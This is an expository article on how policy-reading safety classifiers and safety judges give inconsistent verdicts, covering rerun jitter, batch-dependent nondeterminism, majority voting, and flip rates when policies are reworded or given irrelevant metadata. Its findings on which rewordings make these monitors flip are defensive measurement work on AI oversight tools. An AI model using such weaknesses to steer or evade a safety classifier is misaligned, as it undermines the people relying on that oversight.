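# Inconsistency and prompt sensitivity in verdicts from policy-reading safety classifiers

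## How a policy-reading classifier reaches a verdict, and what consistency means

A policy-reading safety classifier is a language model that takes a written policy and a piece of content, such as a forum post or a chatbot's answer, and returns a verdict, which is a label for whether the content breaks the policy. Online platforms use these classifiers to moderate posts, and companies that run chatbots use them to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. The classifier reads the policy as ordinary text every time it runs, so its operator can change the rules by editing a document. But the verdict may then depend on how the document happens to be worded. It may also depend on chance, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

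A classifier is inconsistent if its verdict changes when neither the rules nor the facts have changed, or if its verdict stays the same despite a change in the rules that should alter it. Much of the evidence on both failures comes from related systems. A guard model is any model trained to screen prompts, responses or posts for harm, whether the harm categories are fixed in training or supplied by the user. A safety judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether content, or an AI agent's behaviour, is safe under a stated policy.

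Suppose an online marketplace has the rule "Posts must not offer weapons for sale, except tools for cooking or gardening", and a user writes "Selling my father's machete, great for clearing brush". A machete can be a weapon, and two moderators who both know the rule well could disagree about whether clearing brush counts as gardening. The post is therefore a borderline case, an item on which informed people applying the same policy disagree.

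### From labelled examples to written policies

Before language models could follow long instructions, platforms automated moderation by training classifiers on labelled examples. In the standard pipeline that *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes, experts write guidelines, human annotators use them to label a large body of content, and engineers train a model on the labels. The classifier never sees the policy, as OpenAI noted in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It infers a boundary between safe and unsafe content from what the items labelled unsafe have in common. The verdict on the machete would depend on how annotators had labelled similar listings. If the marketplace dropped its exception for gardening tools, it would have to relabel the affected listings and retrain the model.

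Palla and colleagues at Spotify named the alternative policy-as-prompt. The guidelines go straight into the prompt, the text that a language model receives as input, without a labelled dataset in between. Skipping the labelling saves time, but it also removes a way of averaging out errors. Annotators misread guidelines, but many of their mistakes cancel out over thousands of examples. A prompt has only one wording, so its quirks can affect every verdict. The practice has spread despite this drawback. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released policies on six areas of risk to teenagers, written as prompts for developers to copy and adapt.

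Pasting a policy into the prompt does not by itself make a guard model apply it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two well-known guard models, have harm categories that their developers fixed in training. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested another fixed-category guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, on the user-written rules of a benchmark named DynaBench. It caught six of the 267 violations (2.25%), while GPT-5.2, a general model given the same rules, caught 74.91%. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness on random posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of violations caught, was 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built on. Supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

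### One run, step by step

Each run begins with software assembling the prompt. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), who built moderation classifiers at Meta, describe the prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* as the instruction, policy and content joined in that order. The instruction states the task and the form of the answer. For gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier OpenAI released in October 2025, OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the content in the user message. The marketplace's system message would hold the weapons rule and a line such as "return 1 for a violation, 0 otherwise", and the user message would hold the machete post. The model processes both messages as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments.

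Next the model may write reasoning. It produces text one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. gpt-oss-safeguard puts its reasoning in a separate channel before the verdict, and the operator can set the effort to low, medium or high. For the machete, the reasoning might start with the blade, move on to the exception, and then decide whether clearing brush is gardening. Liu and colleagues found that the label's probability, given the reasoning, clusters near 0 or 1, because the reasoning often already states the conclusion. So two runs whose reasoning diverges early could return opposite verdicts, each with a probability near 1. Whether the reasoning reflects what determined the verdict is a separate question, called faithfulness. Some classifiers skip the reasoning. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents one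 with 9 billion parameters that outputs a single token, 0 or 1.

The label can be a digit, a category name, or a small structured record in the JSON format that also holds a rule number and a short rationale. Operators need not take it at face value. Liu and colleagues instead read off the probability of "violation" and compare it with a threshold τ:

verdict = violation if P(violation | prompt) ≥ τ, otherwise no violation.

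They choose τ on a validation set, according to how many false alarms or missed violations the platform will tolerate.

Last, ordinary software parses the output, which is often harder than it looks. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a test of a policy-prompted classifier that guards against data leaks through coding agents, 834 of 927 outputs were valid JSON, and fallback code had to extract a verdict from the other 93. Feng and colleagues applied strict checks to 1,000 outputs from each of several models and rejected 103 from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but only two from GPT-5.2. They counted every rejected output as an error, though a more forgiving parser might have recovered a verdict from some. A verdict therefore depends on the template, model, settings and parser together, and changing any one of these can change the verdict even if the policy and the post stay the same.

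### gpt-oss-safeguard and its scores

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, 120b and 20b, as fine-tuned versions of its general gpt-oss models. Anyone may download, run and modify them. OpenAI says they are meant to let developers apply their own rules, such as a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating or a review site that wants to screen out reviews that look fake. It recommends this approach when harms are new or changing, the domain is nuanced, or a developer has too few examples to train a classifier. The design follows Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI cautions in the model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, that the models will not work correctly without harmony, a fixed message format.

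OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the most demanding classification test. The test put several policies into one prompt and counted an item as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels under every policy.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
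| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

Fine-tuning on policy work added 11 to 14 points over the underlying models and brought the small classifier level with a much larger general model. The all-or-nothing rule makes the absolute scores look poor. OpenAI does not state how many policies each prompt held, but if there were five and errors were independent, a classifier with 86% accuracy on each policy would get all five right on about 47% of items (0.86 to the fifth power). Scores on other tests are higher. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists 91.9% accuracy for the 20b model on a human-verified set. OpenAI reports F1 scores of 82.9% for both sizes on its 2022 moderation data, and 79.3% (120b) and 79.9% (20b) on ToxicChat, a collection of user queries to an open-source chatbot.

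According to OpenAI, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and the model needs enough time and computing power that running it on all of a platform's content is hard. OpenAI itself uses smaller, faster classifiers to select what Safety Reasoner examines. The user guide says that adding policies to the prompt lowers accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. This matters for consistency because adding a rule about counterfeit handbags to the marketplace's prompt should not affect the verdict on the machete. The technical report gives no figures for repeated runs or reworded policies, so its scores don't show how consistent the verdicts are.

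### Four demands on a verdict

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, write a safety judge's verdict as a function of the policy and of the record of an agent's actions. With any kind of content in place of that record, the formula becomes

v = J(policy, content).

A classifier trained on labelled examples has the simpler form v = K(content). It doesn't take a policy as input, so it cannot react to the policy's wording or follow a new policy. The verdict of a policy-reading classifier J should depend only on the meaning of the policy and the substance of the content. Four requirements follow from this, each concerning flips. A flip is a change of verdict on one item between two conditions, and the flip rate is the share of items that flip.

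The most basic requirement of consistency is that a classifier give the same verdict when rerun with the same policy, content and settings. The rate at which two such runs disagree is the classifier's jitter. Weng and colleagues measure it by running each prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice, and counting how many of the three possible pairs of runs disagree. If the verdicts on a post are violation, violation and no violation, two of the three pairs disagree.

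The verdict should also survive a meaning-preserving rewrite of the policy, a new wording that leaves the correct verdict unchanged:

J(policy′, content) = J(policy, content).

"Except for tools for cooking or gardening, posts must not offer weapons for sale" moves the exception to the front and alters nothing else, so the machete should fare the same under it. Since some verdicts would flip on a plain rerun anyway, Weng and colleagues subtract the jitter:

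excess flip rate = flip rate under the rewrite − jitter.

If 12% of verdicts flip under the new wording and jitter is 4%, the wording accounts for 8 percentage points.

The verdict should also stay the same when the content is reworded without changing the facts: J(policy, content′) = J(policy, content). For example, "For sale: machete that belonged to my dad, ideal for cutting back brush" offers the same object for the same use as the original post. Rewording needs care because even a small edit can change the facts. Without the words about brush, the post would lose its best reason to qualify for the exception.

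Finally, the verdict should change when a change in the policy's meaning reverses the correct answer. A classifier's steerability is the degree to which its verdicts do this. Moderators disagree about the right answer for the machete post under the marketplace's own rule, so two clearer rules make a better test. A steerable classifier returns "violation" for the post if the marketplace bans "all blades, including tools", and "no violation" if it widens its exemption to "tools for cooking, gardening or clearing land".

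Meeting the other demands means little unless a classifier also meets this one. A judge that ignored the policy would pass any test of policy rewording, as Weng and colleagues observe, and a program that printed "no violation" for every post would never change its verdict. Benchmark designers have built tests that check whether verdicts depend on the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), on image classifiers, pairs cases in which the image stays the same but a different policy reverses the right answer, and gives credit only when the model gets both right. *LPG* (2026) deletes from the prompt every rule that an unsafe example violates, which makes "safe" the correct answer, so a model that still returns "unsafe" is judging by the content alone.

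### Accuracy is not consistency

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the correct label, is a poor measure of whether a classifier meets these demands. The table below shows how two invented classifiers, A and B, judge the same ten posts under two equivalent wordings of one policy. V stands for violation and N for no violation; errors are in bold.

| Post | Correct | A, wording 1 | A, wording 2 | B, wording 1 | B, wording 2 |
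|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | V | V | V | V |
| 2 | V | V | V | **N** | V |
| 3 | V | **N** | **N** | V | V |
| 4 | V | V | V | V | V |
| 5 | V | V | V | V | **N** |
| 6 | N | N | N | N | N |
| 7 | N | N | N | **V** | N |
| 8 | N | **V** | **V** | N | N |
| 9 | N | N | N | N | **V** |
| 10 | N | N | N | N | N |
| Accuracy | | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Classifier A makes the same two mistakes under both wordings, so its flip rate is zero. Classifier B also makes two mistakes under each wording, but on different posts, so four of its ten verdicts flip. The two classifiers are equally accurate, although A is more consistent. Consistency doesn't make A's verdicts correct, since it wrongly labels post 8 a violation every time the platform runs the check. A classifier that always returned the opposite of the correct verdict would have a flip rate of zero and an accuracy of zero.

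Accuracy limits the flip rate. If each item has one correct verdict, a flip requires at least one error, so the flip rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. It also cannot fall below the difference between them. For A and B, the flip rate can range from 0 to 40%, and they are at opposite ends of that range.

The same arithmetic applies to published results. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a general model, sort playlist requests from a music platform into policy categories, and varied the style of the policy text. A version with altered punctuation had an accuracy of 0.7890 and a more concise one 0.7897. The difference is well within chance, yet the two versions gave different answers to some of the same requests. The accuracies alone are consistent with a flip rate anywhere from almost zero to about 42%. In *PolicyGuard*, the same policy content scored 96.8% in natural language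 and 90.7% as a JSON rubric on the same 927 prompts. That gap means the verdict changed on at least 6% of the prompts, or about 56.

Neither limit helps with the machete post, because both depend on there being a correct verdict. Until the marketplace decides whether clearing brush counts as gardening, nobody can score a classifier's accuracy on that post. But anyone can already test its consistency by running it on the post again, with the rule unchanged or with the exception moved to the front, and checking whether the verdict stays the same.

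## Different verdicts on repeated runs

Suppose the marketplace runs its classifier on the machete post 100 times, changing nothing, and gets "violation" 60 times and "no violation" 40 times. The split comes from how language models generate text and from the servers that run them, not from the rule or the post. An operator can remove only some of these causes.

### Random sampling

Some of the randomness is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading candidates. If candidate i has score zᵢ, then

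P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose the written reasoning on the machete has reached the exception, and at temperature 1 the next word has a 60% chance of being "applies" and a 40% chance of being "fails", which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Sampling at temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T, so the probability of "applies" rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and 88% at 0.2. At temperature zero, the software skips the random draw and takes the top-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

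*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested chat models rather than classifiers, measuring how temperature affects whether they refuse harmful requests. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). Another model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. At temperature 1, the label varied across the five seeds for 12.6% to 23.6% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature zero, it still varied for 4.9% to 12.0%. These figures differ from jitter, which compares two runs, because they count a request if any one of its five replies gets a different label. Part of the variation came from the labelling model, but the chat models' replies also varied under greedy decoding. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of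 the requests.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because the computer rounds away the 0.1 after the first addition, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and a different order can change the scores slightly.

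Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that engineers' common explanation for the order, that the many cores of a graphics chip finish at unpredictable times, is mostly wrong. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time. The order of some operations does depend on which core finishes first, but *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes such operations as uncommon when a modern language model generates text.

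Results usually differ between runs because the server processes requests together in batches, and the size of the batch varies. Each operation on the chip runs as a small program called a kernel, and many kernels split up their sums according to the batch size. A kernel may divide one sum among several cores to keep them all busy when there are few requests, while each core can handle a whole sum when there are many. The scores for the machete post depend slightly on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. The server would repeat its results if given exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls that set.

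The output of a mixture-of-experts model can depend on the batch in another way. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, or experts. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b is a model of this kind, with 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active, according to OpenAI. *DiFR* (2025) points out that limits on how much each expert can handle may make a token's route depend on the other requests in the batch. If a server imposes such limits, the word "machete" could pass through different experts when the server is busy, which changes the computation more than a rounding error does.

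Most of these disturbances have no visible effect, because the top-scoring token is usually well ahead. They can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how small numerical drifts spread through a model's layers and across successive tokens until a token changes. The model then generates the rest of its output from different text.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

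Longer reasoning gives more opportunities for such a split. If each token had a one in 1,000 chance of switching, two runs would diverge within 500 tokens of reasoning about 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), while two runs of a classifier that outputs a single token would differ 0.1% of the time. One run might describe clearing brush with the machete as garden maintenance, and another as land clearance. But different reasoning often leads to the same verdict. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran chat models with greedy decoding and found that 12% to 58% of replies repeated exactly, yet the label for whether the model had refused flipped in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

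### Batch-invariant inference

One remedy is to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this by rewriting the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that they always split each sum the same way. This property is called batch invariance. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

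The fix slows generation. In a separate test with an 8-billion-parameter model on one graphics chip, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel cut that to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the standard software took. *CoRun* (2026) explains that a fixed split that suits a small batch creates extra partial sums in a larger one, and the chip needs time to combine them.

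Later work has reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding batch-invariant kernels to SGLang, a widely available program for serving language models, with an average slowdown of 34%. In one test, a prompt that had produced 18 different outputs in 50 trials produced only one with the new kernels. That first release did not support mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, and LMSYS recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *CoRun* proposes padding batches instead, so that servers can use the faster standard kernels. All of these methods require control of the server. A marketplace that hosts its own classifier could adopt them, but one that pays for access to somebody else's model depends on what the provider offers.

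### Missing verdicts and changing services

A run can also end without a usable verdict, because the model refuses to answer, runs out of space or breaks the required format. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) ran a range of guard models and safety judges five times on the same prompts. gpt-oss-20b, a general model used as a safety judge, gave no verdict on between 260 and 299 of 1,400 prompts per run, although the runs were identical and the temperature was zero. At least 39 prompts therefore got a verdict in one run and none in another. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b gave no verdict on only about nine prompts per run, mostly because it refused to answer. If the operator's software blocks posts that have no verdict, a formatting error has the same effect on the seller as a finding of "violation".

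The service may also change between runs. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a single run from about six months earlier. Most detection rates had moved by less than two percentage points, and changes in the test software explained most of the larger shifts. But Lakera Guard, a commercial guard model, flagged 20.3% of harmless prompts, up from 16.0%, probably because its maker had updated it. GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful prompts fell by 4.3 points, and Waibl and colleagues could not identify why. They warn that "a pinned model identifier does not pin the serving stack", meaning that the software and hardware behind a model can change while its name stays the same. This is not strictly jitter, since the system has changed, but an operator who sees only the model's name may be unable to tell the difference.

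### What an average hides

Let p be the probability that a classifier flags a particular item on a given run. Two independent runs disagree if the first flags it and the second doesn't, or the reverse, so

P(disagree) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The chance that two independent runs give different verdicts is zero for an item that the classifier always or never flags, and peaks at 50% when p = 0.5. It is 48% at p = 0.6, the machete's flag rate in the opening example.

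A classifier's jitter is the average of 2p(1 − p) over all items, where p is an item's chance of getting its less common verdict. Different patterns can produce the same average. A jitter of 6.8% could mean that 13.6% of items get each verdict half the time and the rest never change, so the inconsistency affects only a minority of users. It could also mean that every item has a 3.5% chance of getting its less common verdict, which exposes every user to a small risk.

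Three runs per item are not enough to distinguish these patterns. The chance that three verdicts are not unanimous is 3p(1 − p), which is always 1.5 times the chance that two disagree, so both patterns would produce split verdicts on 10.2% of items. With six runs, the first pattern would produce splits on about 13% of items and the second on about 19%.

The best evidence on how instability is distributed across cases comes from Reddit. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026) used a model to check whether moderation decisions follow from the written rules. The model is close to a policy-reading classifier, but it rates how defensible a decision is and does not itself decide whether a post breaks the rules. They ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases. At a temperature of 0.1, they classed 27% of the cases as "rock solid" and 23% as "highly unstable". Instability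 depended more on how ambiguous the rules were for a case than on temperature. At least among contested cases, instability seems to be concentrated in some cases rather than spread thinly across all of them.

An operator cannot identify unstable cases from the model's confidence in its final answer. O'Herlihy and Català found that this confidence stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even when the classification reversed between runs.

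### Majority voting

An obvious remedy is to run the classifier several times and take the majority verdict. With five independent runs, the probability that at least three flag the item is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

At p = 0.7 this comes to 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168, or about 84%. The table gives other values and shows how often two separate five-run votes would disagree.

| Chance of a flag on one run (p) | Two single runs disagree | Five-run vote flags the item | Two five-run votes disagree |
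|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 59% | 48% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| 0.70 | 42% | 84% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 99% | 2% |

Voting works well at p = 0.9, where single runs are already fairly reliable, but does little near p = 0.5, where verdicts vary most. At p = 0.55, the marketplace would need about 270 runs for the majority to come out as "violation" 95% of the time. At exactly 0.5, no number of runs would help, because neither verdict is more likely.

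Larsen's data on chat models show a similarly modest gain. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, the label from a single run matched the majority label from five runs 90.3% of the time, and the majority label from three runs matched it 94.8% of the time. The runs also need to be independent. Five copies of a post sent to a server together at temperature zero may land in the same batch and undergo the same rounding, which would make the vote unanimous even if the model nearly chose the other label.

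### Measured jitter

Weng and colleagues published the clearest measurements of jitter at temperature zero, for five safety judges. With three runs per item, the jitter determines how many items get split verdicts.

| Safety judge | Items | Jitter | Items with split verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 200 | 0.7% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 245 | 1.1% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 200 | 5.0% | 15 |
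| GPT-5.6-sol | 200 | 6.3% | 19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 500 | 6.8% | 51 |

Doubling the number of runs to six changed the jitter by at most 0.4 percentage points. Greater capability did not remove it, since GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model of the five, had nearly the highest jitter. The result for Gemini 3 Flash looks better than it should because Weng and colleagues had to drop 55 of the 300 items when repeated runs produced unparseable output.

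Random sampling may partly explain the high figures for the two OpenAI models. Weng and colleagues report a temperature of zero for every judge, but OpenAI's service may have ignored that setting. Waibl and colleagues used temperature zero wherever a provider accepted it, but ran other GPT-5-series models at the provider's default sampling, which suggests that OpenAI did not accept it for those models.

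These figures shouldn't be applied directly to a content platform. Weng and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline cases, which probably raised the jitter. But GPT-5.4-mini had more jitter on the benchmark with shorter, more formulaic records, so ambiguity can't be the only cause. Consistency can also depend heavily on the material being labelled. At its default temperature of 1, Larsen's labelling model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the two replies differently in 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

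No one appears to have published an item-by-item measurement of jitter for gpt-oss-safeguard or any other dedicated policy-reading classifier. Feng and colleagues evaluated AdaGuard, their guard model for user-written policies, only in single runs. *PolicyShiftGuard* reports repeated runs for image classifiers, and *StepGuard* (2026) reports them for a guard model that checks the steps of AI agents, but both give only the spread of overall scores. In *StepGuard*, the standard deviation was below 0.6 points over three runs. Overall scores don't show flips that cancel each other out, and the flips reported in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* very nearly did.

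Waibl and colleagues come closest to measuring jitter, the share of items on which two runs disagree. They ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b five times at temperature zero on 1,100 harmful prompts, and its detection rate had a 95% interval of ±0.6 points across runs. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.48 points, or 5.3 prompts, and so a variance of about 28 in the number of prompts flagged. If prompts vary independently, that variance is the sum of p(1 − p), where p is each prompt's probability of being flagged, and the expected number of disagreements between two runs is twice that sum. That gives about 56 disagreements, or jitter of roughly 5% on harmful prompts. Five runs are very few for estimating a variance, so the true figure could be as low as 2% or well above 10%. The prompts were also all clear-cut, and jitter would probably be higher on posts like the machete listing.

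### Consistent but arbitrary

Using batch-invariant kernels with greedy decoding could eliminate jitter, but it isn't clear that this would improve the verdicts. If the classifier calls the machete a violation on 60% of ordinary runs, a deterministic version will return the same verdict every time, and a near tie between two words in the reasoning may determine which verdict that is. Every seller who posts the same text would then get that verdict instead of a random one on each run. Thinking Machines Lab notes that the same calculation can give a different result on another chip or software version, so replacing the server could permanently reverse the verdict.

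Deterministic inference is still useful because two sellers with identical listings would get the same verdict, and an engineer investigating a complaint could reproduce it. However, rerunning the classifier on a listing would no longer reveal that the verdict was a close call. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference for language models in general, saying that the variability is valuable.

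LMSYS's software can also make random sampling repeatable, so that the same prompt with the same seed always gives the same output, even above temperature zero. An operator could run each doubtful post with about 20 recorded seeds and send it to a human moderator if the verdicts were split. Anyone with the same system could reproduce all 20 runs, and the split would still be visible. But the split only reflects uncertainty under one wording of the rule. If the marketplace moved the exception for gardening tools to the front, the same 20 seeds could give a different split.

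## Rewording a policy without changing its meaning

Two marketplace employees asked to write down the weapons rule would probably word it differently. The operator has to paste one version into the prompt, usually without knowing whether the other would have produced different verdicts. Running the classifier with each version would show how many verdicts flip, but a flip counts against the classifier only if the two versions mean the same thing.

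### When two policies mean the same thing

Weng and colleagues treat a policy as a rule for making decisions and compare two versions of it on six dimensions. A rewrite preserves the meaning only if all six stay the same.

| Dimension | What has to stay the same | An edit to the weapons rule that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Force | How binding the rule is | "must not" becomes "should not" |
| Scope | The conduct the rule covers | "offer weapons for sale" becomes "offer or request weapons" |
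| Exceptions | The exempt cases and what triggers the exemption | "cooking or gardening" becomes "cooking" |
| Burden of proof | Who has to justify the conduct | adding "if the seller explains the intended use" |
| Default rule | The verdict when the facts are uncertain | adding "when in doubt, remove the post" |
| Implied threshold | How serious the conduct must be | "weapons" becomes "dangerous weapons" |

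The marketplace's rule is "Posts must not offer weapons for sale, except tools for cooking or gardening". The version "No post may offer weapons for sale, except tools for cooking or gardening" passes on all six. An editor might add "clearly" for emphasis and write "Posts must not offer weapons for sale, except items that are clearly tools for cooking or gardening", but this adds a default rule that prohibits borderline cases. The machete listing now breaks the rule because a machete isn't clearly a gardening tool, while the original leaves such cases open. Short policies have many gaps like this, and a rewrite can fill one without anybody noticing.

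### An experiment with certified rewrites

Weng and colleagues used these dimensions to test the five safety judges whose jitter they had measured. The judges were general models, and they assessed AI agents' behaviour, not users' posts. Each one read a record of an agent's actions and a policy with six grounds for calling the agent unsafe, such as helping with illegal activity or sharing a user's data without authorisation. The records came from two public benchmarks, ASSEBench (300) and R-Judge (200). GPT-5.4-mini judged all 500, and the others judged smaller samples.

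Another language model wrote the rewrites. Some changed the syntax, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. Some replaced words with synonyms, such as "is prohibited from" for "must not". Others moved exceptions out of the rules into a section at the front. Three human annotators compared each rewrite with the original and certified the pair only if all three found all six dimensions unchanged. 97% passed on the first attempt, and Weng and colleagues regenerated the rest until they passed.

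Weng and colleagues also showed the annotators rewrites that deliberately altered the meaning, by softening "must not" to "should avoid" or by describing safe conduct before unsafe conduct, and only 30% of those passed. Even so, the standard for preserving meaning may have been lenient. In the paper's example of synonym replacement, a ban on sharing "private information without verified authorization" becomes a ban on disclosing "confidential data without confirmed consent". A court can authorise a disclosure without anyone's consent, so a careful classifier could be right to change a few verdicts.

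Each judge did three identical runs, which gave the jitter, and assessed every record once under each rewrite. In the table, "excess" is the excess flip rate, and "all three" pools the three meaning-preserving types of rewrite. The flip rate is the sum of the published jitter and excess.

| Safety judge | Jitter | Flip rate, all three | Excess, syntax | Excess, synonyms | Excess, exception moved | Excess, all three |
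|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 5.5% | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | −0.8% |

Moving an exception was the most harmful change for three of the five judges, and synonyms had little effect except on Gemini. The figures are rough because the samples are small. For example, the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's 9.1% runs from 3.2% to 14.6%.

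Subtracting the jitter changes the judges' ranking. Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini have similarly high plain flip rates, and Claude Haiku has the lowest. After the subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini is second best and Claude Haiku is second worst, because almost none of Claude Haiku's flips are noise. Weng and colleagues report slightly higher plain flip rates for Gemini and DeepSeek than for GPT-5.4-mini, although they remark that GPT-5.4-mini would look the most unstable without the correction.

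### What the subtraction can hide

The excess flip rate has an awkward property. Suppose the classifier flags the machete on 60% of runs under the original wording and on 90% under a new one. A run with each wording will disagree 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), against 48% for two runs with the original wording. The excess flip rate is therefore −6 points, although the new wording has made a violation far more likely. In general, if p is the chance of a flag under the original wording and q the chance under the new one,

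excess flip rate = (q − p)(1 − 2p).

This is zero when p is 0.5, for any q. It is negative when the new wording pushes a verdict further in the direction it already leaned.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) uses a better design. It ran 25 general models as judges of text quality and factual accuracy, gave each model two wordings of the same instruction, and repeated both. Subtracting the average jitter of the two wordings from the rate at which their verdicts disagree gives an expected excess of (p − q)², where p and q are the chances of a flag under each wording. This expected excess is never negative. For the machete it is 9 points, which still looks small for a 30-point change in the chance of a flag.

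Noise can therefore make a judge look insensitive to wording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of calling it directly, its agreement with itself on yes-or-no questions about facts fell from 100% to 91%, and the apparent loss from rewording fell from 4.4 points to 1.0. They don't interpret results where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time. All five of Weng and colleagues' judges would meet that threshold.

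The figures for safety judges may be distorted in a second way. Weng and colleagues use the majority of the three original runs as each record's baseline verdict, and the paper implies that they count flips against it. A majority varies less than a single run. If a judge flags an item on 90% of runs under either wording, a new run will differ from the majority about 12% of the time, while two single runs will differ 18% of the time. Subtracting the full jitter would then overcorrect by up to half the jitter.

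This would matter most for the two OpenAI models, whose true excess could be about 3 points higher than the table shows. On the R-Judge records, GPT-5.4-mini's excess was −2.9%, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Either the subtraction removed too much or the rewrites made that judge more decisive. The result for GPT-5.6-sol is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that wording has no effect on a frontier model's verdicts.

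### Metadata and changes of strictness

Weng and colleagues also added irrelevant notes to the policy, such as a version number, a review date and an evaluator's ID. This flipped 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts, 5.0% of DeepSeek's, 3.5% of Claude Haiku's and 2.5% of Gemini's. Subtracting each judge's jitter, given in the table above, leaves roughly 3.7, 0, 2.8 and 1.4 points respectively. Of the 43 flips, 35 went from safe to unsafe, which is stronger evidence that the notes had an effect than the number of flips. Perhaps a version number makes a policy look more official, and so stricter. Operators can avoid the problem by keeping such notes out of the prompt.

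Changing the policy's meaning had a much larger effect. Weng and colleagues wrote a strict version, under which the judge should answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and a lenient version, under which it should lean towards "safe". Switching from strict to lenient flipped 32% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 70.5% of DeepSeek's, the lowest and highest rates among the five judges. Of the 516 flips in total, 515 went from unsafe to safe, which shows that the judges were using the policy.

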